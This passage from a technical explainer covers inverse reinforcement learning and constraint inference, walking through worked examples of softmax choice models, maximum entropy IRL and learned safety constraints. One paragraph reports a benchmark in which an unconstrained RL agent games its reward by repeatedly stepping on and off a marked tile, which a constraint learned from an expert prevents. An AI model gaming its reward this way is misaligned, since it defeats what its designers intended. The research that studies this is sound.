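Setting β to 1 doesn't change the ratio of the costs. Doubling β and both costs leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the original values from the doubled ones. An agent with costs of 1 and 4 and a β of 2 would diagnose about 56% of the first group and 44% of the second, and the analyst would recover costs of about 0.5 and 2, which still have a ratio of 4. The smaller costs reflect the agent's less consistent choices, not less concern about errors.

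McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, attributes this procedure to Joseph Berkson, who in 1944 converted observed frequencies to log-odds and fitted the weights by least squares. It is quick, but it requires repeated choices in the same circumstances. An analyst without repetitions can group similar cases, but this biases the estimates somewhat, and with more than three or four variables there is often no satisfactory way to group them.

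### Maximising the likelihood

When every case is different, the usual method is maximum likelihood. The analyst looks for the costs that give the highest probability to the choices the agent actually made. Since probabilities of separate choices multiply, she works with the logarithm of the product, which is a sum:

L(c) = Σ log P(aᵢ | xᵢ, c),

where aᵢ is the choice in case i and xᵢ is the information about that case. With costs of 1 and 4 and β = 1, each diagnosed patient at p = 0.3 adds log 0.62 = -0.47 to the total and each undiagnosed one adds -0.97.

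The slope of L with respect to each error's weight shows how to improve a bad guess. It equals the predicted number of those errors minus the number expected from the agent's actual decisions. For the 200 patients above, the agent's decisions gave 77.6 expected false alarms (62 × 0.7 + 38 × 0.9) and 17.6 expected missed illnesses. If the analyst first guesses a weight of 1 for both errors, softmax predicts 56.0 false alarms and 24.9 missed illnesses. The agent tolerated more false alarms and fewer missed illnesses than this guess implies, so the first step lowers the weight on false alarms and raises the weight on missed illnesses. Both slopes are zero at the best-fitting weights, which are 0.98 for a false alarm and 3.92 for a missed illness.

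This search is easy for a computer. McFadden notes that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, meaning it is shaped like a single hill, so any method that keeps going uphill reaches the same answer. According to Bierlaire, the main condition for this shape is that each option's value must be linear in the weights.

The exception is an agent that is too consistent. Suppose it diagnoses every patient whose probability of disease is above 0.25 and none below 0.15, with no patients in between. For any threshold in that gap, doubling both costs makes the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the fitted costs grow without limit. The data only narrow the ratio of the two costs to between 3 and 5.7.

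How the analyst collected the cases also matters. McFadden warns that if people enter a sample because of what they chose, as in a survey of commuters carried out on board a train, the ordinary likelihood generally gives the wrong answer, however large the sample. Suppose a hospital keeps the records of every patient the agent diagnosed but of only half the patients it did not. This doubles the apparent odds of diagnosis at every p, and the analyst recovers costs of about 0.3 and 4.7, a ratio of 15 instead of 4. Charles Manski and Steven Lerman correct for this by reweighting the observations, which here means counting each undiagnosed patient in the remaining records twice. A collection of incident reports about an agent's mistakes would need the same kind of correction.

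### Adding a third option

The formula extends to any number of actions. Suppose the agent can also defer the decision at a flat cost of 0.5. At p = 0.3 and β = 1, it defers 43% of the time, diagnoses 35% of the time and rules out the illness 21% of the time. Diagnosing is 1.65 times as probable as ruling out, as it was before deferral was available.

This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets the analyst compare any two options without considering the rest, but it does not always hold. Suppose the hospital replaces the single deferral option with two that are identical in practice, "refer to Dr Lee" and "refer to Dr Khan", each costing 0.5. Softmax predicts that the share of deferrals rises from 43% to 60%, although the agent has gained nothing. An analyst who fits the formula to such a menu will misjudge the cost of deferral. McFadden describes models in which the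 hidden influences on similar options can be correlated, but in 1976 their choice probabilities took too much computation to be practical for more than five options.

### Sequences of actions

A driver crossing a city makes dozens of choices, and each turn determines which turns are possible next. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by applying softmax to whole paths. A path ζ has feature totals f(ζ), such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns, and its probability is

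P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where θ·f(ζ) is the weighted sum of the totals and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over every possible path. The weights here are rewards, so a harm has a negative weight, and the noise parameter is again set to 1.

The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues justify the formula. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the driver's average feature totals. They choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as matching the totals requires, and it has the softmax form.

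The gradient takes a few lines to derive. The logarithm of a path's probability is θ·f(ζ) - log Z(θ). Averaged over the observed paths, this is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ - log Z(θ),

where f̃ is the driver's average feature totals. The slope of the first term is f̃. The slope of log Z(θ) is the slope of Z divided by Z, or Σ f(ζ)exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z(θ), which equals Σ P(ζ)f(ζ). That is the average the model expects. So

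∇L(θ) = f̃ - Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. It is the same comparison as in the diagnosis example, with the sign reversed because the weights are now rewards instead of costs.

A driver has three routes to work. The first takes 10 minutes and has two dangerous crossings, the second takes 12 minutes and has one, and the third takes 15 minutes and has none. Over 100 trips she takes them 38, 38 and 24 times, which averages 11.96 minutes and 1.14 crossings. With both weights at zero, the model predicts averages of 12.33 minutes and 1.00 crossings. The first fitting step therefore makes the weight on minutes negative and the weight on crossings positive, so stopping there would wrongly suggest that she likes danger. Once the weight on minutes is substantially negative, the model predicts too many crossings, and later steps make the crossing weight negative too.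 The weights settle at -0.46 per minute and -0.92 per crossing, which means she treats a dangerous crossing as equivalent to two minutes of delay.

A city has far too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working with states, which for a driver are road segments. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination. For each state, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways of continuing from there, using the totals already computed for the states that come next.
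3. Divide each action's share of a state's total by the whole total. This is the probability of taking that action in that state.
4. Work forwards from the starting point with these probabilities to find how often the model expects the agent to visit each state.
5. Multiply the expected visits by the features of each state and sum them to get the expected feature totals.
6. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the observed totals minus the expected ones, and return to step 2. Stop when the difference is close to zero.

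Applying softmax to whole paths gives different probabilities from applying it at each junction, where each turn is scored by the best route available after it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The junction model gives 50% to the path that doesn't share its first turn and 25% to each of the other two. If a driver really used all three equally, an analyst fitting the junction model would conclude that she disliked something about the first of these.

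The researchers tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, an average of 79% of the distance on the model's most probable route matched the driver's route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route and just under 78% for the best version of the junction model. The gain over the junction model was statistically significant but small. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress and fuel, but none of the features measures danger directly, so the fitted weight on a hard left turn combines the wait, the effort and the risk of a collision.

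### When outcomes are partly luck

The algorithm is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it. This distorts risk weights in particular. Suppose an agent can take a safe road with a fixed penalty of 0.5, or an icy shortcut with a 50% chance of an accident with a penalty of 1. The expected penalties are equal, so an agent that weighs them would split its trips evenly. The approximation averages the exponentiated rewards instead of the penalties and predicts that the agent takes the shortcut 53% of the time. An analyst who uses the approximation, knows the safe road's penalty and sees an even split would infer a penalty of about 1.55 for an accident instead of 1.

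*Maximum causal entropy* is the standard correction. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of whole paths is the sum of two parts, one from the randomness of the environment and one from the agent's choices. Causal entropy is only the second part, and at each step it depends only on what the agent could have known by then. Maximising it gives the even split in the example, because the agent cannot control the ice.

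*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured how much Ziebart's approximations can worsen results, using 50 demonstrations in FrozenLake, a small grid world. A new algorithm reached a log-likelihood of -133, compared with -336 and -365 for Ziebart's 2008 and 2010 algorithms, and its error in the learned reward was less than a tenth as large. This is only one toy environment, but the original likelihood is still in use, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states it in the same form as in 2008.

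### Why difficult decisions reveal more

Any doctor would release a traveller who has just tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so we can't learn from that decision how the doctor weighs public health against freedom of movement. We can learn more from the doctor's decision about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) turns this observation into a theorem about inverse decision theory, in which an analyst watches someone make separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how that person weighs the two kinds of mistake.

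If the weights are scaled so that a false positive has weight c and a false negative has weight 1-c, an optimal decision-maker says yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. In the diagnosis example, c and the threshold are both 0.2. The analyst has to find the probability at which the decisions switch from no to yes, and she needs cases on both sides of it to do so.

Suppose she wants to be within ε of the true c with a probability of at least 1-δ. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that at least p_c·ε of all cases fall within ε above it and as many within ε below. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it is enough to observe

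m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions. If the probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. For a true c of 0.2, that places the cost ratio between about 3.5 and 4.6. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, she needs about 1,850 decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell prove a lower bound of the same form, smaller by roughly a constant factor, so no method can do much better. If the right decision is always obvious, no case falls near the threshold and p_c is zero. Then, for any ε below a quarter, every estimation method will miss some value of c by ε or more at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

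Their result assumes a decision-maker with a perfectly sharp threshold, so halving the error takes only twice as many decisions. When choices near the threshold are random, as in a softmax model, it usually takes four times as many.

The theorem also extends to some decision-makers who are not optimal. Suppose an emergency doctor ignores a heart tracing. Among patients who look alike without it, half have a 5% chance of a heart attack and half a 55% chance, so to this doctor they all have a 30% chance. He treats them all. An analyst who assumes that he used the tracing sees him treat patients at 5% and infers a cost ratio of at least 19. If she knows that he ignored it, she infers only that the ratio is at least 2.3. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the original bound still holds when the analyst knows which restricted set of rules the doctor is choosing from, provided that raising c never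 turns a no into a yes. If she has to work out which information he ignores, the number of decisions she needs grows with 1/ε² and with the complexity of the possible rules, and the result also requires a smoothness condition.

These bounds assume that the analyst knows the true probability in every case, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rare in practice. Yamin and colleagues could ask their language models for probabilities, but most records of human decisions don't include them. Where probabilities are available, an analyst can also compare groups, for example by estimating c separately for insured and uninsured patients to find out whether a doctor weighs the same mistake differently for each.

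### Treating deviations as noise

The softmax model is popular because it gives every possible choice some probability, so one strange choice makes a set of weights less probable but cannot rule it out. The model also predicts how often an agent will make each mistake, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, and an analyst can compare these predictions with new data.

Softmax sometimes mispredicts an agent's mistakes. If a patient has a 99% probability of illness, needless treatment has a cost of 1, a missed illness has a cost of 4, and β = 1, softmax predicts that the agent will leave about one such patient in 53 untreated. Laidlaw and Russell object that doctors do not randomly decline to treat patients who are plainly having heart attacks. Doctors err systematically, for example by overlooking evidence or giving it too much weight, and a model of random errors cannot represent this.

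Consistent choices can look noisy when they depend on something the analyst does not know about. Suppose a triage nurse refers patients above a probability of 0.1 on ordinary nights, a cost ratio of 9, and above 0.4 on nights when the hospital is full, a ratio of 1.5. If the two kinds of night are equally common, an analyst who does not know about the beds sees her refer half of the patients between 0.1 and 0.4. If the patients' probabilities are also spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the softmax fit has a threshold of 0.25 and a ratio of 3, which the nurse never uses. Adding the number of free beds to the list of features would remove the apparent noise. McFadden recommends examining the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted choices, for signs of an omitted variable like this one. Here they would show that her referral rate is flat between 0.1 and 0.4, where softmax predicts a steady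 rise.

A less demanding approach drops the formula for the noise. McFadden describes a method by Manski that picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. It does not assume a Gumbel distribution or any other specific distribution, but it uses the data less efficiently, and it would not have found the nurse's second policy either.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, instead model the imperfections explicitly. They object that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes an ideal or nearly ideal agent and recovers a single utility function, mainly as a step towards copying its behaviour. Their framework separates how an agent forms beliefs from how it acts on them, with parameters for biased beliefs and for limits on how flexibly the agent can adapt its decisions. A doctor who overreacts to a test result then appears to have a biased belief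 rather than unusual costs or a high β. However, the analyst must decide in advance which kinds of imperfection to allow, and each one she adds gives the same choices another possible explanation.

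## Inferring constraints instead of weights

So far the analyst has known the agent's constraints and inferred its weights. Sometimes, though, an agent's goals are easier to specify than its constraints. A courier wants to deliver parcels quickly, but a list of everything she would not do to save a minute would be long and hard to write. An analyst who knows the agent's reward can instead infer its constraints from the rewarding options it passed up.

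Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. An agent gets more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The agent trains in a simulator without the lion, so it learns to take the lower bridge and would be eaten in the real world. The expert, as this literature calls the observed agent, takes the upper bridge and arrives later. An observer who knows only that the expert wants to arrive soon can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge.

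That conclusion depends heavily on knowing the reward. If the expert likes the view from the upper bridge, the observer will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, concede that it is hard to tell whether an agent is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. They assume the reward is known to make the problem manageable.

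### Hard and soft constraints

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c(s, a), for taking action a in state s, and a budget α to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ α.

Here r is the reward, E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

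The constraint is cumulative, meaning it limits the total cost of a trajectory, not the cost of any single step. If costs are never negative and α is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent can never take an action that has a cost. If α is positive, the constraint is soft, and a trajectory can cost more than α as long as the average does not.

Gaurav and colleagues give the example of a 3-unit energy limit. Three trips that use 2, 2 and 5 units meet the soft limit because they average 3. The hard version attaches a cost to exceeding 3 units and sets the budget for that cost to zero, which rules out the third trip. Soft constraints suit settings where outcomes depend partly on chance. Driving always carries some probability of a collision, so a hard constraint against collisions would forbid it.

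### The inference loop

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between the forward problem and a correction to the constraint. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Start with no constraint.
2. Find the best policy under the current constraint.
3. Compare that policy's trajectories with the expert's.
4. Tighten the constraint where the policy earns reward that the expert left unclaimed.
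5. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy behaves like the expert.

Suppose a driver can reach work over a bridge in 10 minutes, or by one of three roads in 12, 15 or 25 minutes. The analyst knows that she follows the softmax model with a weight of -0.46 per minute. On ten trips she takes the 12-minute road eight times and the 15-minute road twice. If nothing were forbidden, she would take the bridge on about two trips out of three, and the probability that she would avoid it on all ten is about one in 59,000. Forbidding the bridge therefore makes her trips about 59,000 times as probable. She never took the 25-minute road either, but forbidding it as well makes her trips only 1.02 times as probable, because she would rarely take such a slow road anyway.

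An earlier algorithm by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry works in just this way. It adds one forbidden state or action at a time, always the one that raises the likelihood most. This requires a list of every candidate and a model of how actions lead to states. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for permitted actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps. The slope of the log-likelihood is then

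(average of ∇log ζ over the expert's trajectories) - (average of ∇log ζ over the policy's trajectories).

Each update raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes. This is the same comparison of observed with expected behaviour that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses to fit weights. An extra term in the objective pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the learned constraints forbid no more than is needed to explain the expert's behaviour.

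Step 2 is the slow part because it requires training an agent from scratch, or nearly so. Anwar and colleagues save time by reusing trajectories from an earlier policy for several updates. They reweight each trajectory step by the ratio of its new ζ to its old ζ, and train a new policy once the new and old constraints differ too much.

One test concerns reward hacking, where an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. The agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track and collects a reward of 3 whenever it moves onto a marked tile. Without a constraint, it repeatedly moves off and back onto a single marked tile and earns more than the expert, which drives the laps. A constraint learned from the expert's laps prevents this.

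Two other tests used simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for covering distance. Running backwards is easier for both, but the experts could go no more than 3 units in that direction. Agents trained with the learned constraint matched the experts, as did agents trained with an adapted version of GAIL, a well-known imitation method. Agents trained with a plain classifier, which had only learned to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

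The GAIL variant fell behind when Anwar and colleagues transferred the Ant's constraint to two other robots, a simple point that earns reward for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their own method allowed expert-level performance. Agents trained with the constraints from the GAIL variant and the classifier never broke the true constraint, but they earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, even though that agent's runs ended as soon as it broke the true one. The constraints from both baselines forbade too much. For the GAIL variant, this didn't show in the original environment, because an agent that only has to copy the expert doesn't need the options the expert ignored.

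### Recovering a limit on the average

Anwar and colleagues' method handles only hard constraints. Gaurav and colleagues use a similar loop to find a limit that the expert meets on average. They fix the budget in advance and learn only the costs. This loses no generality, because doubling both the budget and every cost allows the same policies.

Suppose a driver chooses each day between a motorway, with a reward of 2, and a back road, with a reward of 1. She takes the motorway on 30% of days. The analyst fixes the budget at 1 and starts with no costs, so the best policy is to take the motorway every day. The analyst then sets costs that make that policy as costly as possible while keeping the driver's average cost within the budget. This gives a cost of 1/0.3 = 3.33 per motorway trip and zero for the back road. The best policy that stays within the budget under these costs takes the motorway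 on 1/3.33 = 30% of days, which matches the driver, so the loop stops after two rounds.

The loop takes more rounds when there are more options. The analyst keeps every policy found so far, and in each round chooses the costs that make the lowest total cost among those policies as high as possible. Gaurav and colleagues prove that this converges to the expert's behaviour if no other policy achieves the same reward. Their practical version, which raises the cost of a weighted mixture of past policies, is easier to compute but has no such guarantee. It still converged in their experiments, which included simulated robots and real highway driving.

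As the loop proceeds, the policy comes to resemble the expert, so the update pushes the cost of the same behaviour both up and down. Gaurav and colleagues reduce this conflict by giving less weight to trajectories that look like the expert's.

A mixture of choices can arise without a soft constraint. A driver who chooses by softmax and has no limit would also take the motorway on 30% of days if she disliked it slightly. The method attributes the mixture to a limit because it assumes the analyst knows the rewards.

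### Learning from several tasks

The ten trips to work gave almost no evidence about the 25-minute road. Kim, Swamy and colleagues explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* why learned constraints nevertheless tend to forbid such options. Many methods reward the learner for keeping its behaviour varied, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert then forbids every state the expert didn't visit, whether or not it was dangerous.

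They address this by watching experts perform several tasks that share a constraint. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making toast or washing up. If the driver takes the 25-minute road to visit a friend on Saturday, that road must be permitted, while a bridge seems more likely to be prohibited with each errand on which she avoids it. In each round, Kim and colleagues solve the forward problem separately for every task, then pick the single constraint that penalises the learners most relative to the experts, averaged over the tasks.

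Recovering the true constraint exactly would take many different tasks. The proof requires as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 125 for a grid of 25 cells with five possible moves. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward in every task.

Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems, because an agent needs to know the constraint only in places where its tasks might lead it. A large enough random sample of tasks shows how well each candidate constraint would do on average across the population they were drawn from. The number of tasks required by their bound grows with the square of the tasks' length and of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

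### Whether a constraint is just a large weight

If the driver always picks the best available route, a bridge penalty equivalent to slightly more than 2 minutes explains her trips as well as a prohibition does, and so does a penalty equivalent to an hour. All three predict the same behaviour on the original road network.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between constraints and weights with an example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a particular state, while the second-shortest earns 9 and avoids that state. The expert always takes the second path. An analyst can explain this by forbidding the state or by giving it a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. With η = 0.1, the first path is worth 10 - 1.1 = 8.9, so the expert prefers the second.

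In a new environment, the first path still earns 10, or 8.9 after the penalty, but the second earns only 9 - 2η, or 8.8. An agent with the penalty therefore takes the first path, through the state that the expert avoided, while an agent with the constraint still takes the second.

The penalty failed because it was only just above 1, the lower bound set by the demonstrations. They set no upper bound, and a penalty of 1,000 would have deterred the agent in both environments. A hard constraint is the limiting case, in which no reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

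A soft constraint also differs from a weight because its Lagrange multiplier adjusts when rewards change, keeping the agent within the limit. The driver who takes the motorway on 30% of days behaves as if each motorway trip had a penalty of 1, which makes the two roads equally good. If the motorway's reward rises from 2 to 2.5, a driver with a fixed penalty of 1 will take it every day. A driver with the 30% limit will still take it on 30% of days, and her multiplier will rise from 1 to 1.5.

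### Evidence for and against learning a penalty

A penalty is easier to learn than a constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning constraints requires solving three nested problems to find the cost c, the multiplier λ and the policy. The policy maximises the reward minus λc, so only the product of the multiplier and the cost affects it. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each member, the analyst can learn this product directly. She then doesn't need to find the multiplier separately, which leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

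They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, with five training runs of 5 million steps for each. The constraints mostly limited how far a robot could move in one direction. They measured the reward an agent earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. With a few refinements to stabilise training, the penalty method beat the standard constraint method by a statistically significant margin on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations.

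Hugessen and colleagues also trained both methods on HalfCheetah demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. Both methods kept violations close to zero, and the penalty method earned significantly more reward only in the 20% case. They caution that results varied a lot between runs. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one in the constraint method, which could account for some of the gap.

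These experiments tested the agents in the environments where they had trained. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens in a different environment. They first confirmed that penalties take less data to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples is smaller for the penalty method by a factor of (1-γ)², or a hundredfold when γ is 0.9, though the true difference could differ because both figures are upper bounds. The constraint method needs the extra data to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's.

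They then transferred what each method had learned in four small gridworlds to new versions of those worlds. The agent's chance of making a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the gridworld. The penalty method learned faster in the original worlds but produced unsafe policies in the new ones. With the learned constraints, violations in the new worlds fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

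This test is severe for a penalty because multiplying the goal's reward by 15 while leaving the penalty unchanged makes the penalty 15 times smaller relative to the reward. An analyst who knew about the change could have rescaled the penalty. But an agent that meets larger rewards after deployment will have no analyst to do this, and that is when a safety limit matters most.

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent out of forbidden regions that the old and new environments share, but the proof does not cover dangers that exist only in the new one. It also fails for soft constraints, because an agent can offset a risky visit with safer behaviour elsewhere. They still expect learned soft constraints to hold up better than penalties when the rewards change.

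Hugessen and colleagues maintain that their approach loses nothing in transfer, because an analyst can use the learned penalty as the cost function of a constraint in the new environment. In the example of the two paths, the analyst would forbid the state with the penalty of 1.1 and ignore the penalty's size. That would work, and it means the two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Yue and colleagues transferred the penalty with its size unchanged. However, the agent has to solve a constrained problem in every new environment to find the right multiplier, which brings back some of the work that the simpler method avoided. For predicting how an agent will behave when the stakes change, the location of the penalty is more informative than its size.

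### States from which failure is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues describe the constraint in their example as independent of the environment's dynamics (how actions lead to new states). *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that learned constraints are not always independent of the dynamics.

Suppose a car is heading towards a tree at 20 metres per second and the driver can't steer around it. On a dry road the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the tree, but a car 15 metres away at that speed will hit the tree whatever the driver does. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves.

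Entering the tube means hitting the tree, so a driver who plans ahead to avoid the tree also avoids the whole tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the tree and forbidding the tube therefore lead to the same best policies, so safe demonstrations cannot show which of the two the driver had in mind. They also prove that an idealised version of the inference loop returns the tube, provided that the expert's behaviour is varied enough to cover every state outside it. This is because the loop forbids the states that an unconstrained learner visits and the expert never does.

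Their experiment used a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, while the other had less than half as much control. A standard solver computed the true tube for each. The tube was larger for the sluggish car, and the constraint learned from each car's demonstrations resembled that car's tube. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest this is why the problem had gone unnoticed, as earlier studies mostly used agile systems.

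The tube depends on the condition of the road. If rain halves the car's braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed. An analyst who watches drivers in the rain will learn that a car at 20 metres per second must never be within 50 metres of the tree. On a dry road, this constraint keeps the car 25 metres farther from the tree than necessary. The larger distance is also not evidence of greater caution, because the drivers may mind hitting the tree just as much in both conditions.

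Moving a constraint in the other direction is safer. A planner that uses the dry-road constraint on a wet road has to look ahead and keep out of the smaller tube, so with the weaker brakes it must already start braking at 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues order the tubes so that the less agile system's tube contains the more agile system's, which means any path that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller. This implies that a constraint from a moderately agile system would not make a less agile one too cautious, although they say it would.

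Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With the wet and dry roads, this gives the 25-metre zone, and adding cars with better brakes would shrink it towards the tree. They leave testing this to future work. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics.

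### Shared limits and individual preferences

The methods above take the reward as known and usually assume that every expert has the same one. But drivers in a city, for example, share its speed limits and differ in how much they care about time or scenery. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, which infers the shared hard constraints and each group's preference weights together.

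MOCI repeats three steps. It first estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each group. It then fits each group's weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability. Finally, it forbids the unvisited states whose exclusion most increases the likelihood of all the trajectories, stopping when the increase falls below a threshold.

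In the test, two kinds of simulated expert crossed a grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. The method received 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from each kind. It recovered the main preference of each kind and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless tiles that no expert had visited. Other methods attach a confidence level to each inferred constraint, which could help flag tiles marked by mistake.

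On a grid of 25 cells, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. If each cell is either right or wrong, the first error corresponds to fewer than one wrong cell, the second to about six and the third to about nine.

Little of this improvement seems to come from separating the two groups. In another test with 50 sets of trajectories, MOCI's average error was 0.023 when it allowed for two groups and 0.027 when it treated everyone as one group, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between sets. Fitting some preference weights, instead of relying on a reward supplied in advance, may have contributed more.

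MOCI also needs the number of groups in advance and cannot represent soft constraints. Its threshold controls how readily it treats avoidance as a prohibition. A threshold that is too high makes MOCI miss real barriers, and one that is too low makes it mark a tile as impassable when the experts merely disliked it.

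## What behaviour alone cannot tell apart

Drivers who dislike a road and drivers who are not allowed to use it can make exactly the same trips. Other pairs of explanations are just as hard to tell apart, even with unlimited, noiseless data and no constraints affecting the agent's choices. Normalisation does not separate them either, because it fixes only the scale of the weights.

### Harms that rise together

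Suppose the vehicle that chooses its speed v can injure its passengers or pedestrians. At every speed, the expected harm to passengers is v²/2 and the expected harm to pedestrians is twice that, v². With weights a on delay, b on passengers and c on pedestrians, the best speed satisfies

-a(1-v) + b·v + 2c·v = 0.

An observer who sees the vehicle travel at a speed of 0.3 learns that 0.3b + 0.6c = 0.7a, so b + 2c is about 2.33 times a. The vehicle could still be protecting only its passengers (c = 0) or only pedestrians (b = 0). Watching it on ice, which triples both harms, doesn't help, because the vehicle slows to 0.125 and the new equation, 0.375b + 0.75c = 0.875a, is the old one multiplied by 1.25.

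The observer can test for this problem by writing each observation's equation as a row in a table, with one column per weight, and finding the table's rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. With p weights, a rank of p-1 determines the weights up to scale. A lower rank leaves other sets of weights that fit equally well, unless restrictions on their signs rule out these alternatives. The vehicle has three weights, so the observer needs a rank of 2, but the dry and icy roads together give a rank of only 1.

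Observing the vehicle on a road without pedestrians gives the missing equation. If it drives at 0.5 there, then 0.5b = 0.5a, and the weights on delay, passengers and pedestrians are in the ratio 3 to 3 to 2.

A table can also pass the rank test and still be nearly useless for separating the two weights. Suppose the observer has no road without pedestrians, but has one where the harm to pedestrians is 1.9 times the harm to passengers instead of twice. The vehicle drives there at 0.306. If the observer reads this as 0.310, the inferred ratio of the passenger weight to the pedestrian weight changes from 3:2 to about 1:6. The combined weight b + 2c is much more reliable, and it is enough to predict the vehicle's speed wherever the harm to pedestrians is twice the harm to passengers.

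### Conditions for linear-quadratic control

Linear-quadratic control, the setting Kalman studied in 1964, has exact conditions for when behaviour determines the weights. The state x is a list of numbers such as position and speed. At each step it changes to Ax + Bu plus random noise, where u is the control. The agent minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q contains the weights on squares and products of the state variables, and R contains the weights on control effort. The best control is u = Kx for a fixed matrix K, so an observer can learn only K from the agent's controls.

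Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, work through an example that amounts to a cart on a track. The control changes the cart's speed, and the speed changes its position. The true cost is position² + u², but the same control is also optimal for

position² + 2α·position·speed + α·speed² + u²

for any α between 0 and 1. The next position is position + speed, so the extra terms equal α times the change in position² over one step. Over a long run these changes cancel, except for the difference between the final and initial values, and the average of that difference shrinks to zero. (Noise adds a constant that the control can't affect.) If speed is what makes the cart dangerous, an observer cannot tell a controller that puts no weight on speed² from one that gives it a weight of 0.9.

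Zhang and Ringh fix R in advance and prove that another Q fits the behaviour exactly when non-zero symmetric matrices ΔP and ΔQ exist with

BᵀΔP = 0 and ΔQ = ΔP - AᵀΔPA,

provided that Q + ΔQ and P + ΔP never produce a negative cost. P is the matrix for which xᵀPx measures the future cost of being in state x. With as many independent controls as state variables, BᵀΔP = 0 forces ΔP to be zero, and the cost is unique. The cart has one control and two state variables. An analyst who has good reason to exclude the product of position and speed from the cost can still recover its weights, because this forces α to be zero.

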